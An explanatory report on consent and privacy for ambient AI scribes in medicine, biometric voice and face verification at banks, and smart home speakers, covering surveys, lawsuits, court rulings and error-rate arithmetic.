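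For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the questions about AI scribes, 29 were comfortable with one listening and 11 were not. Sixteen said they would be less open with the doctor, while 24 disagreed. The share who would be less open is smaller than the share in New York who would censor themselves on sensitive subjects, but few patients have much sensitive information to withhold about a fracture.

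Slightly more of the English patients trusted their doctors (30 of 54) than trusted the health-care system to protect their data (26). Twenty-four wanted the clinic to ask for consent every time it used a scribe, 12 wanted it to ask at every visit, and six were happy to agree once for all future visits. The other 12 didn't want a scribe at all. Thirteen people said they would rather not be told when a clinic was using a scribe, which is hard to reconcile with so many wanting to be asked. Some of them may have misread the question.

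The survey results on age conflict. In California, the youngest patients were the most likely to expect a bad effect (20 of 64), whereas in England people over 60 were the most likely to want no scribe (8 of 21). These groups are too small to settle the question, so a clinic would do better to ask each patient than to guess by age.

### Asking in the consulting room

A few of the clinicians in New York said they used a "gut feeling" to pick out patients who wouldn't like the scribe, and left it off for them. One didn't use it with a man who had a heavy accent, because neither of them knew whether it would recognize his speech. Guessing spares people an awkward question, but patients the clinician misjudges could miss out on the benefits of a scribe.

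According to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, many physicians who asked patients for consent struggled to explain where the data went, who could see it and what a breach would mean. Patients can't always know at the start of a visit what they will want to discuss, and some who had agreed to the recording hesitated, or asked the doctor to turn the scribe off, when the conversation reached their mental or sexual health.

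A patient may also find it hard to refuse. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one New York physician asked. Some clinicians wanted reception staff to handle consent before the visit, but others felt it would be sneaky not to ask just before recording. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients in advance, then confirming consent in the room. They also suggest letting patients accept a scribe for routine visits but decline one for mental-health assessments.

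Neither step works well on a hospital ward. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some inpatients, such as those with dementia or delirium, can't consent at all. In intensive care, relatives and specialists come and go during the conversation. Clinicians in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* wanted everyone present to know about the recording but worried about how to manage it. A bystander, such as a son who walks in halfway through a discussion of his mother's treatment, may speak before anyone has time to tell him about the recording.

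### Recorded therapy sessions

Kaiser's mental-health clinicians can use a scribe made by Abridge, which records the whole session. Several told a reporter that Kaiser wouldn't explain how it handled the recordings, so they couldn't explain it to their patients (The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*). Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union representative, said managers recommended the scribe to colleagues who had fallen behind on their notes and faced discipline. She also said patients feel guilty about refusing because they hear how much the scribe helps their therapist.

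Kaiser replied that clinicians must get consent, that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, and that it doesn't use the data to train AI. If so, its patients are better protected than many others. One physician in the New York study understood that recordings there could be kept for up to a year and studied to improve the product. Kaiser could presumably have ended much of the dispute by giving its therapists the same answers it gave the reporter.

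Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, was a patient herself when her doctor told her he would be using the scribe, without asking whether she agreed. She refused and he stopped recording, but she sensed that he was uncomfortable afterwards, and she later changed doctors. This is a trust cost even if nobody misused the audio. These accounts come from a few people, some of them staff in a dispute with their employer, and don't show how common such experiences are or whether recording makes therapy less effective.

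HIPAA gives extra protection to a therapist's notes about what a patient said in a session, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. A therapist might once have written "discussed family conflict" in the chart and kept the details in a private notebook. If a scribe puts those details into the chart and the therapist doesn't remove them, the details lose the extra protection.

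### The lawsuits over Abridge

Patients have sued at least five other health-care groups over their use of Abridge. No court is known to have decided whether any of the five broke the law.

The most detailed allegations concern Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. Jose Saucedo says he learned of a recording only when he read the notes from his July 2025 appointment. He alleges that the notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented to it. According to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Saucedo also claims that Abridge's software inserted such statements automatically. The complaint says the clinic apologised, confirmed that it had recorded him, and said the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Sharp told de Marco that it couldn't comment on pending litigation.

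A standard sentence about consent saves time for a doctor who has asked, but if it appears whether or not she asked, it is not evidence of consent and may mislead later readers of the chart. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At California's $5,000 per violation, that could in theory cost Sharp $500 million.

Saucedo's lawyers also rely on California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which they say requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. The act has an exception for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf. Sharp could argue that this covers Abridge, but the exception wouldn't excuse a secret recording.

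Three patients made similar claims against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in April 2026. Their complaint, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that the two groups recorded consultations without clear notice and sent them to the servers of Abridge, which is not a defendant. The complaint is vaguer than Saucedo's about what happened at each appointment. It says only that Abridge's handling of the recordings "may involve" access for purposes such as improving its models.

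A lawsuit in Pittsburgh involving Allegheny Health Network claims that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). Pennsylvania, like California, generally requires everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording.

The case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is more about what happened to the recordings afterwards. A parent of two young patients says nobody told her family about the scribe, and that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products. The hospital said it would "strongly dispute the allegations" and described its technology as secure and compliant with HIPAA (Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Ohio usually requires only one participant's consent to record, so the clinician's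 agreement may have made the recording itself legal, and the claim about Abridge's use of the conversations could matter more.

Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst interviewed by The Markup, said that contracts between health systems and vendors vary widely on training, retention and the removal of identifying details. Kaiser's statement that its data don't train AI is therefore little evidence about Dayton, even though both use Abridge. Patients rarely see these contracts, so a family in Dayton would find it hard to check whether its data train AI without suing.

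### Does a patient have a right to the audio?

In March 2026, a scribe recorded Gail Raphael's last telehealth visit with her primary-care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. Raphael and the doctor discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and the doctor ended the visit by withdrawing from her care. The clinic wouldn't give Raphael the recording, and she asked a court to order the clinic to hand it over.

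Washington law gives patients a right to see and copy their recorded health-care information, except information that a provider compiles and uses solely for certain purposes, including "administrative purposes". On 7 August the judge ruled for the clinic, interpreting "administrative purpose" as "for the internal operation or use of an institution" and finding that helping a doctor write up a visit qualified.

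The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, had supported the clinic. According to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the AMA, the association compared the audio to dictation or handwritten jottings. It argued that only the final note belongs in the patient's record, because only that note contains the doctor's professional judgment and guides her care. A few doctors in New York also feared that a scribe would capture a complaint they hadn't dealt with, and that a patient could later use it against them.

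Raphael argued that the exception didn't cover her recording. The judge's definition does seem broad, since a clinic uses almost every record internally, including the chart. The comparison with dictation is also imperfect, because dictation contains what the doctor chose to say after the visit, while the recording contains the patient's own words and everything the doctor told her. If they disagree about what happened, the final note is the doctor's account, and the audio is probably the only neutral evidence.

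The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. But if others follow it, selected employees of a vendor may be able to play a recording that the patient can't, when she might reasonably want access for herself and not for them.

### Why the Illinois law mostly stops at the clinic door

Patients are unlikely to recover the large damages available under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law. The act excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for health-care treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

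The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023). Two nurses had sued over cabinets that scanned their fingerprints before dispensing medication. They argued that the whole exclusion was about patients' data, so the hospitals needed the nurses' written consent. The court held instead that the two parts of the exclusion are separate, and that the second depends on why someone collects the information, not on whose it is. The scans helped the hospitals give patients the right drugs, so BIPA didn't cover them. The court added that it wasn't excluding all biometric data from health-care workers, so a hospital that scans fingerprints only to record when its staff arrive probably still needs their consent.

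Suppose a patient in Chicago brings her daughter to a consultation, and the scribe computes a voiceprint for everyone in the room to work out who is speaking. The patient's voiceprint falls under the first part of the exclusion. Her daughter isn't a patient, but the second part probably covers her voiceprint too, as long as the scribe uses it only to write the note. If the vendor kept the daughter's voiceprint to develop a different product, she might have a claim that her mother wouldn't. Illinois's separate eavesdropping law still protects both of them from secret recording.

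### Diagnosis from a photograph

The same exclusion applies to patients' faces, which doctors can use to look for genetic conditions. Many of these conditions slightly change the shape of the face, but a family doctor may see a particular one only once in a career. A doctor can upload a photo to an app called Face2Gene, which uses a neural network to compare it with the faces of people who have known conditions. The app returns a ranked list of possibilities, which the doctor can check with a genetic test. This can shorten a search for a diagnosis that often takes years.

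Gurovich and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, trained their system on more than 17,000 photos covering over 200 conditions. When tested on 502 new photos, its first ten suggestions included the right condition 91% of the time. Everyone in those photos had a genetic condition, so the test doesn't show how often the system would wrongly flag a healthy child. Still, the claim made for this system is more modest than most claims to diagnose illness from a voice, because a doctor already suspects a genetic condition and a laboratory test can confirm or rule it out.

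The system also improves when more patients share their photos. In a 2017 study by Lumaka and colleagues, an early version recognised Down's syndrome in 80% of Belgian children but only 37% of Congolese children. After further training on African faces, the rate for Congolese children rose to 95%. A blanket ban on reusing patients' images would have prevented this improvement.

A photo of a child's face taken to help diagnose a genetic condition is hard to make anonymous. HIPAA counts a full-face photograph as an identifying detail, and blurring the face would remove the features the doctor needs. A genetic diagnosis can also reveal something about the child's brothers, sisters and parents. The parents usually decide whether to share the photo, and the child may later wish they hadn't shared it.

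### Is a scribe part of treatment?

Unlike a face-analysis app, which helps a doctor make a diagnosis, a scribe only writes things down, so some clinicians in the New York study wondered why they needed consent to use one. Gerke and Simon conclude that the US legal doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't require doctors to tell patients about a scribe or its risks. The doctrine covers the risks of a medical or surgical procedure, which a doctor must disclose so that the patient can decide whether to have it. In their view, a scribe that transcribes and summarises a conversation isn't a procedure and plays no part in choosing the treatment.

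This also has some merit beyond the legal point. Doctors don't ask patients for consent to type notes, and a long explanation takes up some of the time that the scribe is supposed to save. One physician found that asking for consent made some patients suspicious.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that doctors don't need the kind of consent they would get before an operation. State recording laws can still require the patient's agreement, and Gerke and Simon think doctors' ethical duty to disclose is probably broader than their legal one. Unlike typing, recording with a cloud service also sends the patient's voice to another company.

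Paperwork and treatment are also harder to separate than the argument implies. If a scribe leaves an allergy out of the note and the doctor misses the mistake, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. One New York physician said a scribe had given a patient a diagnosis the doctor didn't agree with. The argument will weaken if vendors add more features that suggest diagnoses or treatments.

A scribe can also affect treatment by changing what the patient says. Gerke and Simon describe an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. XY refuses the scribe on a form stating that refusal won't affect the visit. At the clinic, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor explains that she relies on the scribe and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. When the doctor later asks if there are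 any other questions, XY says no and doesn't ask about the drugs.

The clinic has XY's consent and an accurate note, but the doctor still doesn't know about the mushrooms. If she had offered to turn the scribe off for part of the visit, XY might have asked about them. Typing two minutes of notes herself would have taken up little of the time the scribe saves her.

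## What do bank customers give up when their voice or face proves who they are?

A bank customer has to prove who she is, because without a check the bank would have to give her money to anyone who used her name. At most, she can choose how to prove it. By contrast, a patient can turn off an ambient scribe and still see her doctor.

Older ways of verifying customers can cause problems too. In August 2025 an older woman in New Zealand phoned her bank about her statements and couldn't answer its verification questions. She said the employee was hard to understand and the first question would have been difficult for anyone. The call made her feel like a scammer, and she lost access to online banking. The Banking Ombudsman's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) found that the bank had done nothing wrong. A voice check might have spared her this, but the bank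 would have had to store a measurement of her voice.

### What a voice check is meant to stop

A thief who phones a customer's bank posing as her often knows a lot about her already. Criminals trade account numbers and birth dates from past breaches, and her mother's maiden name may be on a genealogy website. By answering enough security questions correctly, the thief can reset her password or change the phone number that receives her security codes. American Express' *Experience the Convenience and Security of Voice ID* argues that a voice check could help catch an impostor who has all of this information.

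A voice check compares the caller's voiceprint with one from an earlier call and gives the bank a score. Amazon's Voice ID could also estimate how closely a caller matched known fraudsters and how likely the voice was to be synthetic or a recording. But AWS provided the fake-voice estimate only if the business had turned on fraud detection, so a bank that used only the basic check could accept a match without testing whether a live person was speaking.

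HSBC credited its voice check with protecting customers from £249 million of telephone fraud in 2020 and almost £1 billion since 2016, according to *HSBC report 50% drop in telephone banking fraud*. These are the bank's own figures, and they don't measure how much of the money a PIN would have protected. Attempted fraud by phone halved in 2020, but some fraudsters may have tried another bank instead. HSBC also compares new calls with a library of fraudsters' voiceprints, according to HSBC UK (2021).

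### Opening an account with a selfie

A bank has no voiceprint or photo of a new customer, so to open an account through an app, she usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, computes one embedding from its portrait and another from the selfie, and compares them. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking her to turn her head or by looking for the glow of a screen.

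These checks are meant to stop thieves from borrowing or laundering money through accounts in other people's names. They also let customers open an account from home, which helps people who can't easily get to a branch. In return, the bank and often a vendor receive a customer's face along with her legal name, birth date and document number, the combination that made the Discord theft so serious. She usually can't have the records deleted soon after the check, because anti-money-laundering rules generally require banks to keep identification records for five years after a customer leaves.

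An attacker can hold a photo, mask or screen up to the camera (a presentation attack) or use software to feed the app a fake video as if it came from the camera (an injection attack). An injected video has no paper edge or screen glow for the liveness check to detect. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require face-recognition systems to detect presentation attacks and recommend that fewer than 7% succeed in testing. The latest revision also covers injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

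In early 2025, the research firm Datos Insights surveyed 73 financial institutions, and 77% called deepfakes a moderate or high threat to their application processes, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

A customer gives up much less when she unlocks her banking app with her phone's built-in face recognition. The phone checks her face, and the bank learns only whether it matched. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device where possible, because an attack on a central system can affect many more people.

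### Do banks ask first?

Chase can enroll customers in voice recognition without their doing anything. According to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*, the bank creates a voiceprint while an employee handles the customer's request. Customers can choose to answer security questions instead, but they have to know about the voiceprint to refuse it.

In 2014, an Associated Press investigation published by Newsday found that Chase and Wells Fargo were quietly taking voiceprints from some callers to catch fraudsters. In Britain, First Direct recorded customers' voice patterns before it launched its voice recognition service in 2016, but let them opt out (Brodie, 2016, MoneySavingExpert). A proposed class action later accused Chase of examining Californians' voiceprints without their knowledge or consent (Dissent, 2022, *Chase Bank Does Not Secure Consent Before Capturing, Examining Calif.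 Callers’ Voiceprints*).

Other banks ask customers for consent. USAA's *Voice ID FAQ* directs customers to a consent page. Lloyds Bank, which belongs to the same group as Bank of Scotland, asks for consent on the phone and then has the customer repeat "My voice is my password". Anyone who declines can use a security number, a password or security questions.

Passive enrolment protects customers who would never get round to signing up and spares them from repeating a phrase. But a bank could keep most of that convenience by asking one question at the start of the call.

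Some customers who want a voice check can't have one. In November 2025 Halifax, another brand in the Lloyds group, told a customer that he wasn't eligible and wouldn't say why. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, decided this was fair because other security measures were available and a bank needn't discuss its security systems. Lloyds advises against enrolling with a speech synthesiser because some of these machines share the same voice, so a customer who relies on one could sound the same as several other people.

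### How many honest callers should a bank turn away?

Imagine a bank that receives a million calls, of which 1,000 are from impostors. If the voice check wrongly rejects 2% of genuine callers, it turns away 19,980 of them. If it wrongly accepts 1% of impostors, it lets in 10. The middle row of this table shows that result, and the other rows show what might happen if the bank moved its acceptance threshold (all the rates are invented):

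| Threshold | Genuine callers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4,995 (0.5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Middle | 19,980 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
| Higher | 59,940 (6%) | 2 (0.2%) |

Moving from the middle threshold to the higher one keeps out eight more thieves and rejects 39,960 more customers. If each of those customers then spends an extra minute on security questions, they lose 666 hours in total. The higher threshold may be justified if each thief would have emptied an account, but not if rejected customers can't get through at all.

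The number of impostors in this example is realistic. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) cites data from around 2024 in which about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent, or about 1,333 per million.

Even with a good system, most rejected callers are genuine, because genuine callers far outnumber thieves. At the middle threshold, the share is about 95%. Employees who see failed matches will learn to expect a customer with a cold or a bad line, and a confident thief can take advantage of that.

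Repeated attempts also help impostors. If a thief has a 1% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, he has an almost 8% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Resembling the customer helps much more. According to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*, HSBC's system rejected a customer's twin seven times and accepted him on the eighth. The twin couldn't withdraw money, but he could see balances and move money between accounts.

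### Cloned voices

A false-acceptance rate normally measures how often a system accepts impostors who use their own voices. It doesn't account for people who actively impersonate the customer, and NIST gives this as one reason for limiting the use of biometrics. A thief with a voice-cloning program can fool the system much more often than a random stranger can.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds account with an AI-generated copy of his voice. He had uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Lloyds still assures customers that only they can get into their accounts by voice. A Wall Street Journal reporter also fooled a bank. Senator Sherrod Brown then wrote to six large US banks to ask how they protected customers, and whether they used old voice files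 to train their algorithms (Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*).

Raising the threshold is a poor defence against cloning. A stranger's natural voice usually scores well below the customer's, so a bank can set the threshold between the two. But a good clone scores about as high as the customer does on an ordinary day, so a threshold high enough to reject the clone will often reject the customer too.

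As voice cloning improves, a voiceprint protects a customer's account less than it did in 2016, yet she still hands over an identifier that can be used to identify her for years. A thief doesn't have to steal the voiceprint, because he can copy her voice from a wedding video or a voicemail greeting.

In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was terrified that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint to "move a lot of money", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said AI had "fully defeated" that method and most others, including checks in which a customer takes a selfie and waves, but not passwords. He predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis".

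Altman knows what voice models can do, but he gave no figures on how often they get past banks' systems. He also co-founded a company that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, so he stands to benefit if other checks fail. The guidelines that NIST published the same month are harder to dismiss. Banks don't have to follow them, but the government services they cover are forbidden to use voice comparison to authenticate people. Those services may use face recognition only together with a physical device, such as a phone or security key, and must always offer a non-biometric alternative.

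It is less clear how much money thieves have stolen by cloning voices to pass these checks. American Banker surveyed 125 executives in banking and payments in spring 2025, and a third said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes. The survey did not establish how many of those attacks succeeded or how many targeted a voiceprint. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, describe an employee who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. That thief fooled a person, so banning voiceprints wouldn't have prevented the theft.

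### Is voice one layer among several?

Banks and their advisers say a voice match shouldn't be enough by itself. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at Datos Insights, told American Banker that banks were combining voice with a PIN or a security question, and with software that looks for deepfakes. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* advertises "No more PINs" but adds that customers may still need a PIN for riskier transactions.

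How much a second check helps depends on whether the caller has to pass both. Suppose the voice check rejects 2% of customers and security questions reject 5%. A thief passes the questions 20% of the time. He passes the voice check 1% of the time with his own voice, or 50% of the time with a clone. These figures are also invented, and the calculation assumes that passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the other.

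| | Either check is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Customers rejected | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Thieves accepted, own voice | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| Thieves accepted, cloned voice | 60% | 10% |

If a bank accepts either a voice match or correct answers to security questions, adding the voice check gives a thief another way into the account. It barely helps him if he uses his own voice, but with a clone he succeeds three times as often as against the questions alone. Banks still have a reason to accept either check, since a customer who has to pass both saves no time. Letting voice replace the questions for a balance enquiry, but requiring both for a transfer, seems a reasonable compromise. The customer can't easily tell which arrangement her bank uses.

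Software that detects fake voices adds further protection, but Goldstein and Sattar report that it is often less accurate on ordinary phone calls, where noise and compression distort the sound. It also needs updating as new cloning programs appear.

### When the vendor leaves

AWS stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID in May 2025 and shut it down a year later. Amazon did not cite voice cloning as the reason. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) recommended one-time codes or Pindrop, another voice-verification company, so Amazon evidently still considered voice verification usable. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant, attributed the shutdown to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*.

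Businesses that moved to Pindrop could not take their voiceprints with them. Amazon told them in its newsletter to enrol callers again, although Biometric Update reported that they could transfer the data. Amazon's account is more plausible, since one model usually cannot use a voiceprint made by another. A customer who had agreed to one company's voice check therefore had to give her voice to a second company to keep using the service.

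Amazon's software let a business delete a caller's voiceprint immediately and the associated recordings within 24 hours (AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID speaker, watchlist, and fraudster management APIs*), but the caller had to rely on the business to delete them.

### Calls from Illinois, servers in Virginia

In the United States, customers who object to a voice check have often sued under BIPA, the Illinois law that requires written consent for a voiceprint. In May 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in one such case, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2026). According to the ruling, people in Illinois phoned John Hancock, a Massachusetts company, about their retirement accounts. AT&T routed the calls to Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia. Amazon sometimes asked Pindrop, a Georgia company, to check the caller's voice, then sent Pindrop's report and the call to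 John Hancock.

The callers alleged that Amazon and Pindrop had collected their voiceprints without consent. They lost against both companies, but for different reasons.

Pindrop won because the judges decided that it was a financial institution. This sounds strange for a security company, and the callers argued that it was wrong. The judges reached their answer by following a chain of definitions:

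1. BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law from 1999 that includes rules on financial privacy.
2. That act defines a financial institution as one whose business is engaging in certain financial activities.
3. Those activities include anything that the Federal Reserve has found to be closely related to banking.
4. A Federal Reserve regulation lists "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions".

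The callers accepted that Pindrop authenticated John Hancock's customers during financial transactions, so the judges held that BIPA didn't apply to it.

The reasoning is consistent, but the Federal Reserve wrote its list to determine which businesses a bank's parent company may run, not who needs permission to take a voiceprint. Read literally, the phrase "nonfinancial transactions" could even exempt a vendor that checks callers for a pizza chain. Earlier rulings had reached different results, according to Lopez and Hasan's *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2026). One judge exempted Northwestern University because it lends money to students, but another refused to exempt a company that had described itself as a leader in entertainment software.

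Amazon won because it handled the calls outside Illinois. Illinois laws apply only inside the state unless they clearly provide otherwise, and BIPA does not. The callers therefore had to show that Amazon's alleged misconduct took place "primarily and substantially in Illinois". They asked the court to consider where the people harmed were, rather than where the servers were. But the judges focused on Amazon's conduct and found that it had received the calls in Virginia, stored no voiceprints, and had no employee in Illinois with access to biometric data.

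This makes callers' protection depend on a choice they can't see. Whether BIPA covers a woman calling from Chicago may depend on where a company rents its computers. Under the Samsung ruling that Mayer Brown described, a company can also avoid BIPA by leaving the template on the customer's phone. That at least keeps the template from the company, whereas moving the server to Virginia does nothing for the caller's privacy.

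An out-of-state server may not always protect a company. In 2019 another federal appeals court considered the same question in a case about Facebook's face recognition and let Illinois users continue their suit as a group. It reasoned that the state's lawmakers probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity happened elsewhere. The callers in *McGoveran* also had little evidence about Amazon's activities, partly because the trial judge, who had repeatedly warned them about deadlines, refused to give them more time to collect it.

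### The Schwab case

Norma Cisneros, a Charles Schwab customer, sued Nuance, which supplied the brokerage's voice check. Schwab was exempt from BIPA, and in August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled that Nuance was exempt too. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), Judge Frank Easterbrook followed the reasoning in *McGoveran* and noted that ruling for Cisneros would create a conflict between federal appeals courts.

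Easterbrook's wording is narrower in one respect, because he held that Nuance is exempt "to the extent that" it authenticates Schwab's customers in financial transactions. A vendor that also checked callers for a shop would therefore have a harder time claiming the exemption for that work. Illinois courts could still reject both rulings, since federal judges don't have the final say on what a state law means.

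Easterbrook also remarked that, as far as the judges could see, Nuance's data could be used to verify a caller but not to imitate her, and that such systems are "inherently secure". The ruling didn't depend on this remark, which is too optimistic. Some speech synthesisers can imitate a person from her voiceprint, and some voice-check systems, including Amazon's, kept the recordings as well as the voiceprints.

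Pindrop welcomed both rulings and argued that BIPA had protected criminals, because a fraudster will never consent to a check that would catch him. This is a good argument about watchlists, since the software has to analyse everyone's voice to find the few fraudsters. It is weaker for checks on enrolled customers, because a bank can ask for consent at enrolment and question any later caller who refuses the voice check.

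### What financial privacy law gives customers instead

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information and to keep it secure. Customers can opt out of some sharing with outside companies. But Chase explains that even then, the bank may share information to service accounts, respond to court orders and prevent fraud. Those exceptions easily cover a vendor's voice check, so opting out does little to stop it.

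The act also doesn't require a bank to get consent before taking a voiceprint, and customers can't sue under it, so they have to rely on regulators to enforce it. There is a case for one national law, because a bank with customers in fifty states would find it hard to follow fifty sets of rules, but under the exemption customers get a notice about sharing instead of a right to refuse.

Customers have better protection for their money than for their voiceprints. In Britain, for example, a bank generally has to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This gives banks a strong reason to stop using a voice check that thieves can beat, but much less reason to delete the voiceprints afterwards.

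### Five million voiceprints deleted in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), introduced a voice check on its helplines in January 2017. Callers had to repeat a phrase so that HMRC could create a voiceprint. The privacy group Big Brother Watch complained, and the UK's data-protection regulator found that HMRC had not given people enough information or a proper chance to refuse. This broke the GDPR's rules on biometric data, which require explicit consent in most such cases.

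In May 2019 the regulator ordered HMRC to delete every voiceprint it held without valid consent. HMRC deleted about five million and kept about 1.5 million from people who had used the service after October 2018, when it began asking for consent properly.

British banks have to follow the same rules, which probably explains why Lloyds asks for consent and Chase doesn't. First Direct's 2016 practice of recording voices first and letting people opt out would now be hard to defend. British law also addresses Pindrop's objection by allowing an organisation to process biometric data without consent if it needs to do so to prevent a crime, asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and there is a substantial public interest. A bank could try to justify a fraudster watchlist on this ground without claiming that ordinary customers have no right to refuse a voiceprint.

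HMRC's callers didn't have to hire lawyers or prove where a server was, but they received no money. The regulator didn't fine HMRC, although HMRC had been collecting voiceprints for more than two years by the time of the order.

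## How much control do people have over devices that listen and watch at home?

The owner of a smart speaker or doorbell camera has more privacy choices than most patients or bank customers. She can decide how long the company keeps her recordings, switch off the microphone, or unplug the device. But the company decides which settings exist, and it can remove one after she has bought the device. Her visitors and neighbours have hardly any of these choices.

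### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The device then converted their speech to text itself and sent Amazon the text instead of the audio. Only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 had the setting, and it worked only in English and only in the United States, as Jackson explains in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025).

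On March 28, 2025, Amazon removed the Echo setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" and moved everyone who still used it to "Don't Save Recordings". The names are similar, but the new setting sends the audio of every request to Amazon's servers, which process it and then delete it. Owners who had kept their audio at home now have to trust Amazon to delete it.

Amazon told these customers it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It later said it was focusing on the privacy controls customers used most, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Reid reports that only about 0.03% of Echo users had turned on the old setting.

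That figure probably understates how many people would have wanted the setting. If it covers all Echo users, it includes people whose speakers never had it. The setting was also off by default, and Amazon had not publicised it widely. Amazon has a fair point that a new AI assistant is hard to run on a cheap speaker. But that is a weaker reason for removing the setting for people who didn't want the new assistant, since a speaker that could set a kitchen timer by itself in February 2025 could presumably still have done so in April.

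Alexa's "Don't Save Recordings" setting also disables voice ID, which Alexa uses to distinguish members of a household, for example to read out the right person's calendar. Amazon makes voice IDs from saved recordings and deletes both together. Deleting the voice ID protects customers from later recognition, but Amazon could let them keep it without saving their recordings. It could compute a voiceprint when a customer enrols, delete the audio, and check each later request against the voiceprint before deleting that audio too. Google recognises household members by voice and doesn't save the audio of their requests by default, so recognition evidently doesn't require saving every request.

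### What the companies keep by default

By default, Amazon saves Alexa users' recordings until they delete them, but users can change this setting, according to Trusted Reviews. Google and Apple save audio only if the user agrees. Apple repeated this in a January 2025 statement about Siri and added that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

| | Amazon Alexa | Google Assistant | Apple Siri |
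|---|---|---|---|
| Saves audio by default | Yes | No | No |
| Lets people listen to a sample of audio by default | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the text of requests | Yes, but for only 30 days after a chat goes quiet if the owner chooses not to save audio | Yes, if the user's activity setting is on | Yes, for up to two years, under a random identifier for the first six months |
| Can recognise household members without saving the audio of requests | No | Yes | Yes |

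Apple and Google have better default settings for audio than Amazon, but an Echo owner who changes her settings can have the text of her requests deleted sooner than a Siri user can. Apple could respond that it doesn't attach the text to the user's name, which helps unless the request itself contains the name. Google has been replacing Assistant with its Gemini AI, which has its own settings, so an owner who checked her choices a few years ago may need to check them again.

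Amazon says it may keep using data to personalise Alexa's answers while it processes a deletion request, and may keep copies that no longer identify the customer. Joining Alexa+, the generative AI version of Alexa, turns on a mode in which an Echo listens for further requests after it answers, without waiting for the wake word. The owner can turn this mode off.

The surest control is a button on the speaker that cuts power to its microphones and turns on a red light to show they are off. But the owner must get up and press the button again whenever she wants to use the speaker. This defeats much of the speaker's purpose, and may be impossible for someone who bought it because she can't easily get up.

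### Recordings that nobody asked for

A speaker with its microphone on can record people by mistake, because it starts recording whenever a sound's resemblance to a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google" scores above a threshold. If the detector scored the sound ten times a second, it would produce 864,000 scores a day, and an error rate of one in 100,000 would lead to almost nine unwanted recordings a day.

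Raising the threshold might reduce these false activations from nine a day to one, but increase missed commands from 2% to 6%. A household that gives 20 commands a day would then have to repeat about one a day, instead of one every two or three days.

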